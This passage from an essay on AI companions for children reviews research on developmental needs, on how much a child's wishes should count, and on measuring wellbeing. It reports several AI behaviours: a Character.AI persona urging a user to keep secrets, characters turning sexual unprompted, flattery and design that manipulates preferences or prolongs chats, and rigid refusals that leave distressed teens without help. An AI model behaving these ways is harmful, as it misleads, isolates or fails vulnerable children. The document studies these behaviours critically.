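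Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a warm companion need not keep a child away from other children. It compared transcripts of a warm chatbot and a plain one, each talking with a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In both, the chatbot encouraged the pupil to talk to the group, and the pupil decided to try. Among the children who gave a clear answer, 67% preferred the warm version, 14% preferred the plain one, and 19% liked both equally. Among parents, 53% chose the warm version for their child and 29% chose the plain one. If children listen more readily to a warm chatbot, it may be better able to encourage them to talk to their classmates. But the warm version also promised to be there "anytime", which no classmate could do.

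The experiment doesn't show exactly what the children liked. The plain version disclaimed feelings, cited research and spoke of AI in the third person, so it was stiff as well as honest. Kim and colleagues did not test a chatbot that was open about being software but also friendly and funny, which the children might have preferred to both versions.

Participants in a workshop that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, who came from technology companies, research and children's organisations, tried to separate advice from style. They compared two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. Both replies advised a calm talk and a clear boundary. The milder one suggested a trusted adult if the teenager felt stuck. The more intense one claimed to have been through the same thing "at your age" and asked the teenager to report what the friend said, so that they could plan the next message together.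 The participants thought the intense reply riskier, although its advice was just as good. Neugnot-Cerioli sorts the cues that make the difference into three families:

- Anthropomorphic cues suggest a person, for example claims to feel sad, to want something or to have a body.
- Interactional cues concern how the system handles the conversation, including whether it flatters, agrees, or helps the user think.
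- Relational cues present the system as part of the user's life, through talk of friendship, loyalty or an invented past.

Nobody measured how the replies affected real teenagers, so the ranking of risks is an informed guess. A developer can still look for these cues in any conversation and reduce them without changing the advice.

### Regulating emotion

Babies rely on other people to calm them. Children gradually learn to calm themselves, and from about 11 they have to manage stronger feelings while their self-restraint is still developing. Someone who manages a feeling well notices it, names it, waits for it to ease without making matters worse, and then decides what to do.

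Companions seem well suited to helping children name their feelings. Yu and colleagues' interviewees liked how companions paraphrase what a user says and offer words for it, like an interactive diary. Companions are more likely to get in the way when a child needs to wait for a feeling to pass. A child who receives reassurance within seconds of feeling anxious doesn't find out that the anxiety would have passed anyway, and will want reassurance again next time. Parents who answer an anxious child's every worry can have the same effect, but unlike a companion, they aren't available at all hours.

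For some children, though, the alternative to a companion is nobody. A survey in late 2025 asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice or help from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry or nervous. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and 91.7% of them found the advice helpful. AJMC suggests that they may have been satisfied partly because chatbots tend to affirm the user. The study itself, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, did not assess the quality of the advice, and its sample included adults.

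Children who injure themselves often hide it, so their accounts are particularly useful. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* originally had no questions about AI for its adolescent participants, and added them only because the subject kept coming up. Many participants were embarrassed about using AI, but they had used it to get feedback, explore their emotions and deal with worries about confidentiality. They also complained of generic answers and rigid safety filters.

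Those complaints show where a disclosure can fail to lead to help. The child has to say something, get a reply that takes it seriously, learn who could help and how to approach them, and then approach them. A standard refusal with a telephone number may end this process at the reply. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that such responses may protect developers without meeting adolescents' immediate needs, and that general chatbots should instead connect them to support that has been shown to work. Morris works for Koko, an online mental-health organisation, so he has some stake in the idea, but the reasoning is sound. To test it, a developer would have to find out how many children told a person afterwards, which a satisfaction rate doesn't measure.

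In Yu and colleagues' interviews, parents and experts disagreed most over when a companion should alert a parent. Parents tended to judge single events, so one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange was enough for them to call a conversation high-risk. Many wanted notifications about sex, drugs and bullying as well as emergencies. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence, and mostly wanted to reserve alerts for crises. One expert said no teenager would willingly use a companion that passed every conversation to parents.

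The experts' case against routine alerts is stronger than the case for them, because a child who expects an alert will probably stop confiding, leaving the companion with nothing to pass on. They disagreed more about suicide. One wanted any mention reported, as in counselling, while another would start with a hotline and tell parents if the mentions became a pattern. Waiting for a pattern could be disastrous if the first mention includes a plan. Looking for patterns also requires the developer to keep a record of the child's mentions of suicide. The study's 21 interviews can explain the disagreement but are too few to show how common each view is.

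### Forming an identity

Between about 12 and 17, and often for some years afterwards, young people try out beliefs, tastes, ways of speaking and ideas about whom they might love. They see how each one feels and how others respond, and keep some of them. An AI companion lets them experiment with unusually little social risk. A boy who wonders whether he is gay can say so for the first time without anyone at school finding out, and can change his mind the next day.

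However, the companion's response is less informative than a person's because it may accept whichever self the boy presents. Its memory can also make it harder for him to change, for example if the companion keeps referring to political opinions he tried out at 13.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The posters described finding comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing relationships. They also described withdrawing from people, trouble at school, and characters that became romantic or sexual when the user didn't want it. Some felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers selected posts partly by searching for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and nobody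 verified the posters' ages. The results therefore show what some young users can experience, but not how common those experiences are.

Experts disagree about whether companions should engage in romantic role-play with minors. The participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop agreed that no AI system should do so with anyone under 18. But 12 of Yu and colleagues' interviewees, including seven experts, thought some romantic role-play was acceptable for minors in the right conditions, and compared it to fan fiction and teenage novels. Several would allow talk of crushes at 12 or 13 and kissing only later. Nearly everyone ruled out explicit sexual content for all minors, and interviewees were much more worried when the companion rather than the teenager took the lead. The comparison with novels is weakest when the companion leads, because a novel can't adapt to a reader's reaction and push further.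 A developer could reasonably let a 15-year-old write a love story with a companion's help without letting the companion play her boyfriend.

### Play

Play matters throughout childhood, but pretend play is most prominent from about 3 to 7, and games with agreed rules become more common from then until 12. When two children play shops, they have to decide who is the shopkeeper, what counts as money and whether a dragon may come in. They practise inventing rules, negotiating them and keeping to them. Play is also good for children while it lasts, as Gheaus and others insist.

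When a child has nobody to play with, a companion can join in pretend play, for example as a dragon, without getting tired. It helps most when the child decides what the dragon wants. Language models are good at producing plot, but a companion that supplies every twist turns the child into an audience. A companion that accepts every rule also gives the child no practice in working out disagreements, such as whose turn it is. Nor does it offer active physical play, such as running around the garden.

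Entertainment was the most common motive in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, given by 85% of chatbot users. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, which drew on records of what young people typed, found that they relatively rarely sought support for emotional or behavioural symptoms. Its researchers suggest that some may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. If they are right, a developer who looks for distress only outside role-play will miss some unhappy children. The researchers also found violent and sexual role-play, but they did not measure its effects, and their sample was not representative.

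### Effort in learning

Throughout school, children learn partly by struggling. A pupil who tries to solve an equation, gets it wrong and finds the mistake remembers more than one who reads the solution. The pupil wants the solution, so this is one of the clearest conflicts between a want and a need.

The best evidence concerns learning. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a large field experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Their results improved during practice, but students who had used an ordinary chat interface did worse once they lost access to it. Students who had used a version with hints and guardrails largely avoided this decline. Both versions used the same underlying technology, so the difference came from the design.

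Although the experiment used a tutor rather than a companion, it suggests how to test the practice hypothesis about friendship. A girl who writes all her difficult messages with a companion's help may send better messages now but be less able to write her own later. To find out whether she has learned anything, a researcher would have to see how well she writes them without the companion. A companion that asks what she wants to say and comments on her draft is the social equivalent of the tutor that gave hints.

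Some children need more help starting tasks. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents who had trouble with planning, inhibition and emotional control were more likely to use generative AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. A companion that breaks an essay into steps may help a boy who can't begin one, but this help becomes a problem if he can never begin without it.

### Sleep

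Primary-school children generally need 9 to 12 hours of sleep and teenagers 8 to 10. Too little sleep makes it harder to learn and manage emotions. The problem is worst in adolescence, when the body clock shifts later but school still starts early.

A companion can keep a child awake by being interesting at midnight, or wake the child by sending a message. Nagata and colleagues report that dependent or compulsive use of generative AI is associated with poor sleep in adolescents, and that young people themselves describe disrupted sleep. Poor sleep could instead lead to the use, because a child who can't sleep may reach for the phone. Developers have little reason to wait for an answer, because keeping a child up late reduces their sleep whatever first woke them, and a companion can easily check the time and bring a late conversation to a close.

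Late evening is when a distressed child is least likely to find an adult awake. A companion that shut down at eleven would protect most children's sleep but leave a few without help at a dangerous moment. Ending ordinary conversations while keeping emergency help available would serve both needs, though some children would learn to say whatever keeps the chat going.

### Do companions make children lonely?

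Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that lonely and anxious children are more drawn to AI companions. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among those with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help.

A survey taken at one moment can't explain a correlation between loneliness and companion use. Loneliness may lead children to use companions, companions may make children lonely, or something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, may cause both. All three would produce the same correlation, and a larger survey would only measure it more precisely.

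Nagata and colleagues describe a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI. The wish to escape or to connect with someone accounted for this link. Dependence did not predict worse mental health later. These findings favour the view that unhappy children seek out AI. However, the study measured dependence on AI in general, not friendships with companions, and an average effect near zero could hide a minority of children who got worse.

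*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for displacement, though its sample was Character.AI users in general, not minors specifically. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing a year earlier.

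The effect was small. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity of use corresponded to a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing through in-person contact. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with wellbeing, so their results fit displacement but would look much the same if people who had lost touch with their friends had started chatting more.

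A companion may both meet and frustrate the same person's needs. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, researchers surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. A companion might relieve loneliness now while making its causes harder to overcome. The participants were college students, and the researchers warn that the associations don't prove a mechanism.

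An experiment would provide better evidence. Neugnot-Cerioli reports a four-week experiment in which more relational replies from AI systems produced more signs of attachment in adults. Researchers could hardly justify assigning lonely 12-year-olds to a product they suspect of harming them, but they could randomly give existing users one of two safer designs, such as a companion that does or doesn't suggest contacting a friend. Several months later, they could ask how much time the children spend with other children. Friends or teachers could help confirm the answers.

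Whether loneliness is a cause or a result of companion use matters most when deciding whether to take a companion away. If companions cause loneliness, a child who loses one should gradually recover. If the loneliness came first, the child will still be lonely and will also have lost a source of comfort. The distinction matters less to a designer, because in either case many of the heaviest users are likely to be children whose needs other people are not meeting.

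The table lists the needs with approximate ages. The last column rates the evidence on how AI affects minors, because the importance of the needs themselves is much better established.

| Need | Ages when it matters most | Helpful companion behaviour | Harmful companion behaviour | Evidence of effects on minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure attachment to carers | Birth to 5, and in a changed form to 17 | Helps the child tell a carer something difficult | Replaces the carer's comfort or encourages secrets | Very weak: a correlation at ages 11–15 |
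| Friendship, disagreement and repair | 6 to 17, especially from 10 | Rehearses a conversation, then encourages the child to have it | Always takes the child's side or competes with friends | Weak: teenagers' own reports of practice; displacement findings not specific to minors |
| Regulating emotion | Infancy, and again from 11 to 17 | Helps name a feeling and leads to a person who can help | Gives endless reassurance or misses signs of danger | Moderate that users feel helped and that some report harmful replies; weak on lasting effects |
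| Forming an identity | 12 to 17 | Lets the child try out an idea and drop it | Steers the child into romance or keeps bringing up an old self | Weak: online posts and interviews |
| Play | 3 to 12 | Follows the child's lead in a story or game | Supplies the whole story or crowds out other children | Very weak: records of use without outcomes |
| Effort in learning | 6 to 17 | Gives hints and comments on the child's attempt | Does the work | Fairly strong for a mathematics tutor; indirect for companions |
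| Sleep | All ages, especially 12 to 17 | Ends ordinary chats at bedtime and keeps emergency help available | Prolongs conversations or sends messages at night | Weak: correlations and young people's own accounts |

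## How much a child's own choices should count

Even a designer who knew everything a 14-year-old needs would have to decide what to do when the child wants something else. Parents face this choice daily and usually make the final decision. Robert Noggle observes in *Special Agents* that the kind of commands parents give their children would be a form of oppression if imposed on adults. Parental authority therefore needs a justification, and a developer who overrules a child needs one at least as good.

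### Three reasons to respect a choice

Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, discusses three reasons for leaving people's decisions to them. Two come from John Stuart Mill, who thought that adults are usually the best judges of their own good, and that people can benefit from choosing for themselves. The third is that respecting someone as an equal means recognising his authority over his own life, even when he chooses foolishly and whether or not he benefits. A child's choice can also matter in these three ways, as evidence of what is good for the child, as practice for later autonomy, or as a claim in its own right.

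Suppose Omar, who is 13, has saved £200 and asks a companion to help him buy an electric guitar. He has already given up the violin and the drums, each within a month. He knows that he wants the guitar now, but his record suggests that he will stop playing it by spring, so his choice has little weight as evidence. It has a lot of weight as practice. A disappointing purchase at 13 would do him little harm and teach him about his own enthusiasms, and he would learn less if someone stopped him. As a claim, his choice falls in between, since the money is his and the purchase affects hardly anyone else, but few people think a 13-year-old has an adult's full authority over his savings.

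How the companion should behave also depends on why Omar's choice matters. If it matters as evidence, the companion should ask what went wrong with the violin, and could reasonably trust a better predictor if it had one. If it matters as practice, the companion shouldn't choose for him, even if it would pick a better guitar. If it matters as a claim, the companion should give its opinion and then accept his decision. The practice argument almost disappears if he wants to spend £5,000 that his grandmother left for his education, because he can learn the same lesson for £200.

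### Whether a young child's choices are the child's own

In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) describes treating someone like a child as treating her "as if her life is not quite her own to lead", and asks what could justify this. The usual answer is that children choose badly. In a later article, *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro finds this answer inadequate, because adults who choose badly keep the right to do so. An illiterate adult may turn down reading lessons, but a child has to go to school. She takes seriously Howard Cohen's challenge, which is that children could rely on advisers as adults rely on lawyers. Adults would then offer children help without imposing it.

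To answer Cohen, Schapiro argues that a child's choices, whether good or bad, are not yet fully the child's own. She compares childhood to severe depression. If a depressed friend suddenly decides to quit a job she normally loves, it may be permissible to stop her, because the decision comes from the illness and not from her. Schapiro thinks a child is similarly not yet herself, because the child has strong impulses but hasn't settled which ones she endorses. Childhood is therefore a condition to outgrow, and until then a child's opinions are proposals for an adult to approve. A father may let his two-year-old choose her pyjamas, but he will overrule her if she picks a thin pair on a freezing night.

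Schapiro attaches conditions to this authority. Adults must serve the child's interests, help her learn to govern herself, and as far as possible present their rules as principles rather than one person's will. She also thinks only people who already govern themselves can teach a child to do so. If she is right, a companion can't acquire a parent's authority just by being well informed. It is a product that follows its developer's rules, some of which may serve the developer.

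The account fits a toddler better than a 15-year-old. Franklin-Hall points out that adolescents can act on personal values and moral principles, while many adults are still searching for theirs. Schapiro once suggested that children gain authority over one area of life at a time. She now holds that the argument about ownership justifies adults' authority as a whole, and that practical questions, such as whether a teenager is likely to crash the car, determine what adults should allow. This makes a competent teenager's freedom in any one area look more like a privilege than a right.

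Amy Mullin sets a much lower threshold for autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood*, she understands autonomy as governing oneself in the service of a person, activity or principle one cares about. This requires some impulse control, a stable attachment to what one cares about, the ability to connect goals to actions, and confidence that one can achieve some of those goals, but not much self-examination or independence. A 7-year-old who spends a week making a birthday card for her grandfather can meet all four conditions, and her love for him is a source of her autonomy.

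Mullin still allows adults to overrule children who are ill-informed, extremely impulsive or at risk of significant harm. She and Schapiro might well agree about bedtime, but for Mullin the adult who enforces it may be setting aside autonomy the child already has. Her account is more useful to a designer because it focuses on particular areas of life and on whether a relationship supports the child's autonomy in them. But she contrasts autonomous action with action under pressure the child feels, which leaves a gap, because a skilful companion could influence a child who feels no pressure.

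### Protecting adolescents who can already decide

In 2009 Laura Dekker, a 13-year-old Dutch girl, set out to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone. She succeeded in January 2012, but the outcome doesn't show whether letting her go was right. Anderson and Claassen use her legal case in *Sailing alone* (2012) to set out a dilemma. Treating like cases alike seems to mean that anyone competent to sail alone may do so, yet childhood also seems to be a distinct stage that ends at a particular age. They resolve this by considering the whole "regime of childhood", which includes limited liability, parental supervision and fixed age limits, and exists to develop autonomy. They conclude that societies should not let individual children qualify for adulthood by passing a test.

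Franklin-Hall explains why a stage of life could matter even between two equally competent people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To respect people's autonomy is to recognise their equal authority over their own lives, however well they choose.
2. Whether a restriction denies someone this equal authority depends on its place in the person's whole life.
3. Adolescents are at the beginning of life, have not yet taken on adult roles, and will gain full authority in a few years as a matter of course.
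4. A restriction on an adolescent therefore need not deny equal authority, provided that it is sincerely meant to benefit the adolescent, can reasonably be expected to do so, and leaves an adequate range of options for later.
5. Some restrictions of this kind benefit adolescents who already have the minimal competence required of adults.
6. So adults may sometimes restrict a competent adolescent in ways that would wrong an equally competent adult.

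Franklin-Hall developed this argument because the more familiar one, that adolescents lack an ability adults have, is hard to defend. Many adults take irrational risks, act on their passions and never question the values they grew up with. Any standard high enough to exclude most 16-year-olds would exclude these adults too. He cites the psychologist David Moshman, who knew of no form of reasoning that is routine in adults but rare in adolescents. The rise in self-restraint after 18 that Icenogle and colleagues found is only an average, so it can't justify giving a cautious 16-year-old less freedom than a reckless 30-year-old.

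This objection doesn't apply to the argument from life's stages, which doesn't assume that adults are more competent. Franklin-Hall accepts the odd-sounding result that a mother may protect her 16-year-old more than her 22-year-old, even if she thinks the younger one is more mature. But the argument depends heavily on the second and third premises. A temporary restriction can cause a permanent loss, such as a first love or, for Dekker, a record that only a child can set. Adolescence is also a time of preparation partly because societies have made it one. Franklin-Hall concedes that the age of majority is largely conventional, and that a competent teenager who is likely to die young should gain adult authority sooner.

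The fourth premise rules out many restrictions a company might want to impose. A developer who blocks a topic mainly to avoid lawsuits isn't sincerely trying to benefit the adolescent. The argument also doesn't justify restricting a 16-year-old who would gain more from making her own mistake.

Skelton, Black and Forsberg defend protection on different grounds in *Treating Adolescents Differently*. They argue that vulnerability alone can't justify it, because a frail or seriously ill adult keeps the right to decide. The severity of the outcome can't justify it either, because adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives. They propose that "shielding", or some protection from the full effect of their own decisions, is good for adolescents in itself. One may doubt that, since shielding seems valuable mainly when it prevents harm. If that is its whole value, the justification for protection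 depends on the severity of the outcome after all.

Their comparison of medical treatment with marriage is still useful. A court may overrule a competent minor's refusal of treatment but not her consent, while a 16-year-old can refuse a marriage proposal alone but not accept one alone. The difference is that a doctor has already judged the treatment to be in her interests, while nobody has made that judgment about the marriage. Usually nobody has made it about a companion's suggestions either. A 15-year-old who turns off notifications or memory should therefore have the final say, but her agreement to a more intimate persona may need further review.

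Other philosophers think adults should share power with adolescents for a time. Neil Manson's *Transitional paternalism* proposes that competent adolescents should gain authority gradually, with adults reducing their protection before ending it. He prefers the version in which consent and refusal have different force, because he thinks it respects the adolescent's decisions more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts Monika Betzler among those who would protect capable children from very bad outcomes. But she thinks that paternalism towards adolescents is rarely justified, and that they are owed support in close relationships, because they can't become skilled at governing themselves without it. She also believes that later friendships can't make up for missing this support. If she is right, an AI companion that crowded out a parent or a friend would damage an adolescent's autonomy,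 even if it was presented as respecting it.

### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* gives another reason to limit a child's choices. Some rights belong to the adult the child will become, and adults wrong the child now if they close off the options those rights protect. On this view, a companion that encouraged a 14-year-old to leave school would wrong her even if she was delighted with the advice.

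Feinberg did not apply this reasoning to mature adults. As Franklin-Hall notes, he held that respecting an adult's autonomy means not overriding a present choice for the sake of future liberty. Anyone who uses the right to an open future to argue that a 16-year-old should be protected must therefore first show that she isn't yet entitled to choose as an adult does, which is the point in dispute.

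It is also impossible to keep every option open. A girl who spends hours on the violin can't spend those hours swimming, and a rule of keeping as many options as possible would count every serious commitment as a loss. Franklin-Hall therefore asks only for an adequate range of options and opportunities to develop broad capabilities such as knowledge, close relationships, creative work, spiritual life and leisure. He thinks adults may stop a teenager from imprudently leaving school for a career in sport, because many good lives remain available, but may not force a teenager to carry a pregnancy to term.

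A developer can use the narrower version by looking for patterns of use that deprive a child of a whole kind of good, such as close friendship, rather than for the loss of one hobby. But concern for a child's future doesn't account for everything the child loses by being overruled. Gheaus points out that even small children have desires and plans, which paternalism makes more likely to fail.

### When the companion helped to form the wish

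These accounts mostly assume that the child already has the wish when someone else decides how much it should count. But an AI companion may have helped to produce the wish. Zhao's *Designing for children’s autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the manipulation of preferences among the risks of AI for children, and adds that features designed to elicit attachment exploit abilities that are still developing.

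Suppose a boy called Leo could have either of two AI companions for two years. One praises his evenings online, and the other keeps asking about the climbing club. At 16, he says he is glad nobody pushed him into joining things if he had the first companion, and glad somebody did if he had the second. Either developer could cite his approval as proof of good design, so it is weak evidence that the design was good for him.

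Approval is evidence of a good influence only if it is more likely after a good influence than after a bad one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of children later approve of a good influence and 85% approve of a bad one. An approval then multiplies the odds that the influence was good by only 95/85, or about 1.12. A complaint is much more informative. Since 15% of children complain after a bad influence and 5% after a good one, a complaint triples the odds that the influence was bad. Whenever a product tends to win approval regardless of its merits, its developer should learn more from a complaint than from an approval.

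A better check would be for a researcher to ask Leo again after several weeks without the companion, or to explain how it had influenced him and see whether he still approved. The developer could also compare children who used the two versions on measures such as sleep and time with friends, which are harder to change by persuasion than a child's opinions. None of these checks is conclusive, since a few weeks without the companion can't undo the effects of two years with it.

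Parents also shape their children's wishes, usually far more than a companion does. But a child also has friends, teachers and relatives who want other things for her, and she can see whether her parents follow their own advice. A companion's influence is private and tailored to her, and it may earn money for the developer. A companion that tries to stay neutral by always agreeing with her still influences her, because it strengthens whatever wishes she happens to have. The developer therefore has to judge an influence by both its method and its results.

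Mullin's list of ways to support a child's autonomy is a good guide to acceptable influence: giving relevant information, giving reasons for requests, showing interest in the child's feelings and perspective, and offering structured choices that take these into account. A child can question a reason or reject information. A structured choice lets her decide within limits, as when a companion asks whether she wants to stop now or at the end of the chapter, but it becomes a trick if every option keeps her in the app.

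Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge arranges a choice so that one option is easier or more noticeable, and it can work without the person thinking about it. Zhao cites a review that lists four ways designers support children's digital autonomy: nudging, putting abstract ideas into familiar contexts, learning from peers, and scaffolding, which is help that builds on what the child can already do. A reasonable test is whether the developer could explain the nudge to the child and let her turn it off. A screen that dims at ten o'clock would pass, but a companion that sighs when she says goodnight would fail, because an honest developer would have to tell her that the sigh is meant to make her stay.

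Deception, threats and invented needs are unacceptable even for a good purpose. Schapiro objects to deception between adults because it takes away a person's chance to accept or refuse what someone is really proposing. A companion that claimed it would be heartbroken if a girl missed drama club might get her to go, but she would be acting on a false belief about the companion's feelings.

### Three requests

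**A 16-year-old wants to discuss whether she is bisexual and asks the companion not to tell her parents.** Three reasons support respecting her choices. She knows better than the developer how her parents would react, deciding whom to trust is useful practice, and the subject is her own life. Dailey and Rosenbury argue in *The New Law of the Child* that the law focuses too much on parental and state control of children. They want it to promote children's wider interests, including being exposed to new ideas and expressing their identity, and this conversation serves both.

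She can tell her parents whenever she likes, but a disclosure can't be undone, and if they are hostile, she could lose her home. The companion should therefore keep the conversation from them. Her parents may well be loving and helpful, which is a reason to help her think about whether and how to tell them, but not to tell them for her.

The companion must also be honest about how private the conversation is. If the company stores the conversation or a parent can open the app, the companion can't promise that nobody else will know, and it should explain this before she says more. It also shouldn't encourage secrecy, as the Character.AI persona did when it told a user not to tell anyone. If she mentions an adult who is pressing her to meet, her safety matters more than her privacy, and the companion should help her reach someone who can protect her.

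A company may not know whether she is 16 or how mature she is. *Leave them kids alone?*, an article on children's online privacy, reports the criticism that data protection law often leaves "competency" vague, so companies have to interpret it. Alerting parents whenever there is doubt would expose the children who have the most to fear from them. A 12-year-old making the same request would have nearly as strong a case for confidentiality, although the companion should give a 12-year-old less detailed sexual information.

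A 14-year-old who has trained before school since he was 9 tells his AI companion that he wants to quit swimming, on the evening after a bad race. His wish is good evidence that he is unhappy that night, but weaker evidence of how he will feel in a month. He also needs to learn to give up a commitment well, which includes telling the coach himself. Quitting might end his chance of a career in the sport, but he would still have an adequate range of options, so his right to an open future does not require him to keep swimming.

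The companion could ask whether the problem is swimming itself, the coach or the early mornings, and suggest that the boy wait two weeks before deciding. He could easily rejoin after a month, but after two years he would be far behind. His parents pay the fees and his relay team depends on him, so they should have a say in when he leaves, but this doesn't oblige him to swim for another four years. If he still wants to stop after two weeks, the companion should help him explain this to his parents. If he says that the coach humiliates or touches him, the companion should not suggest waiting, because he needs an adult's help at once.

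The developer should also check whether the companion tends to encourage the boy to quit training or to continue, because quitting would give him ten more hours a week to chat with it. He will probably be glad of his decision later whichever choice it encouraged, so his gratitude would be poor evidence that it advised him well.

An 11-year-old who wants the companion to be her "best friend" might mean it as a game, and the companion can then play the best friend in a story. Schapiro thinks children use play to try on ways of being a person, and this game could be an example. If the girl means it literally, her request is strong evidence that she wants closeness, but only weak evidence that a companion can supply it. A companion gives her little practice in friendship because it can't turn her down. She has some claim to decide how to spend her free time, but no claim to have a company tell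 her something false.

A kind reply might be that a computer program can't be a best friend in the way a person can, but that the child can tell it about her day. Saying that it "would love to" hear about her day goes too far, since that suggests a feeling, and "you can tell me about your day" is just as warm. She may be disappointed, and her disappointment matters, so the companion should go straight on to something she enjoys. If the app's advertising had promised her a best friend, the company would have helped create her wish for one and could hardly use it to justify playing along.

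### What should change the weight of a wish

Four factors account for most of the differences between these cases. Each affects one or more of the three reasons for respecting a choice.

| Factor | A child's wish deserves more weight when | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The child understands this decision and is calm enough to weigh it | The wish is better evidence of the child's good, and more fully the child's own |
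| Stakes | A mistake would do little harm | The child can learn from the mistake, and protection has less to offer |
| Reversibility | Granting the wish is easier to undo than refusing it | The child can decide again later, with more experience |
| Whose life is affected | The consequences fall mainly on the child | Authority over one's own life doesn't extend to other people's |

The factors can't simply be added together. A 17-year-old has no authority to publish a friend's private photographs, however mature he is. High stakes don't always mean the adult should decide, because most of the danger can come from overruling the child, as it does for the 16-year-old.

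A child's wish is weaker evidence of what is good for her if the companion helped to create it, and it should count for even less as evidence if the developer profits from it. The wish may still matter for other reasons. A child who has come to love a character will grieve if the company deletes it, no matter who encouraged the attachment, and she should have some say in how the relationship ends.

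Skelton and colleagues distinguish between giving adolescents no authority in an area, full authority, and authority that someone else may review. The 16-year-old should have full authority over whether her parents hear about her sexuality, unless she is in danger. The swimmer's parents can reasonably review his decision. The 11-year-old may decide what game to play, but neither she nor the company should choose what the companion tells her about its own nature.

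## Why adult measures of wellbeing fit children poorly

A developer has to find out whether the children who use its companion are doing well, however it divides decisions between children, parents and itself. The obvious method is to ask them with a wellbeing questionnaire, which a product team could add to an app in an afternoon. Psychologists have refined these questionnaires for decades, but they wrote the best-known ones for adults.

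### Five adult measures

| Measure | What the person does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Rates agreement with five statements about life as a whole, from 1 to 7 | The person has a standard for her life and can survey all of it |
| Cantril ladder | Places her life on a ladder from the worst possible to the best possible | She can imagine both ends, and thinks of her whole life when she does |
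| WHO-5, from the World Health Organization | Says how often in the past two weeks she felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in things | She can remember two weeks of feelings |
| Momentary mood sampling | Reports her mood when her phone prompts her, several times a day | Her moods, added up, show how her life is going |
| User rating of a conversation | Presses thumbs-up or gives stars | What she approves of straight afterwards is good for her |

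Ed Diener and three colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. A total of 31 to 35 counts as "extremely satisfied" and 20 as neutral, according to the form *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024). The scale sets no time frame, so respondents decide how much of their lives to consider, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*.

Most of the five statements in the Satisfaction With Life Scale are hard for a child to judge. To agree that "in most ways my life is close to my ideal", a 10-year-old needs an ideal for a whole life, and hers may be to live on a farm with horses. To rate "The conditions of my life are excellent", she has to judge conditions that her parents chose and that she can compare with few others. "I am satisfied with my life" is easy enough. "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" only makes sense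 if she has wanted things for long enough to get them or miss out. For the last statement, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", an adult might think of a career or a marriage, but a 10-year-old has made hardly any choices of that size. She might give all five statements top marks because she has never imagined a different life, or low marks because her best friend is moving away.

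*Subjective Well-Being in Early Adolescence*, a five-year study, gave every child the adult scale for two years. It then switched the youngest children to a version with simpler wording, to improve their understanding and the quality of the data.

The WHO-5 suits children better because it asks about ordinary feelings over the past two weeks. Researchers often use it with children from about age 9. Its weakness for a developer of AI companions is that it doesn't ask about relationships. A companion that cheered a child up every evening could raise her score while she lost touch with her classmates.

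### Which assumptions fail

An adult who calls her life satisfactory is comparing it with a standard she has usually held for some time, but a child's standard can change within a school term. *Health-related quality of life and subjective well-being among children aged 9–12 years* lists the items in one children's questionnaire, the Students' Life Satisfaction Scale, including the statement "My life is better than most kids". A girl who moves from a poor school to a rich one may answer this differently the following week, although her home, health and friendships are the same.

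Children also have fewer years to compare the present with. A 40-year-old can compare a bad year with many others, but a 9-year-old remembers perhaps five years, and not much of the first two. Children's preferences are also less stable. Omar, the 13-year-old who gave up the violin and the drums, each within a month, could truthfully report in October that he had what he wanted and in November that he didn't.

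Momentary mood sampling, which psychologists have used with teenagers since the 1970s, avoids these difficulties because it asks only how the child feels now, but mood alone can be misleading. *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being* (Raghavan and Alexandrova, 2015) gives the example of orphanages where children suffer severe neglect. Visitors often notice how calm and quiet the children are, but the children have stopped crying because nobody comes. A mood survey might find little distress among them, even though they are missing the years when they should be learning to trust people and can't easily catch up later. The opposite error is also possible, since a well-loved toddler can have several tantrums a day and be doing fine.

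User ratings are the weakest measure of wellbeing, because they record only whether the user approved of a reply. They also come only from conversations with the companion, so they don't reflect an afternoon that a child spends at a friend's house instead.

### What children took "best interests" to mean

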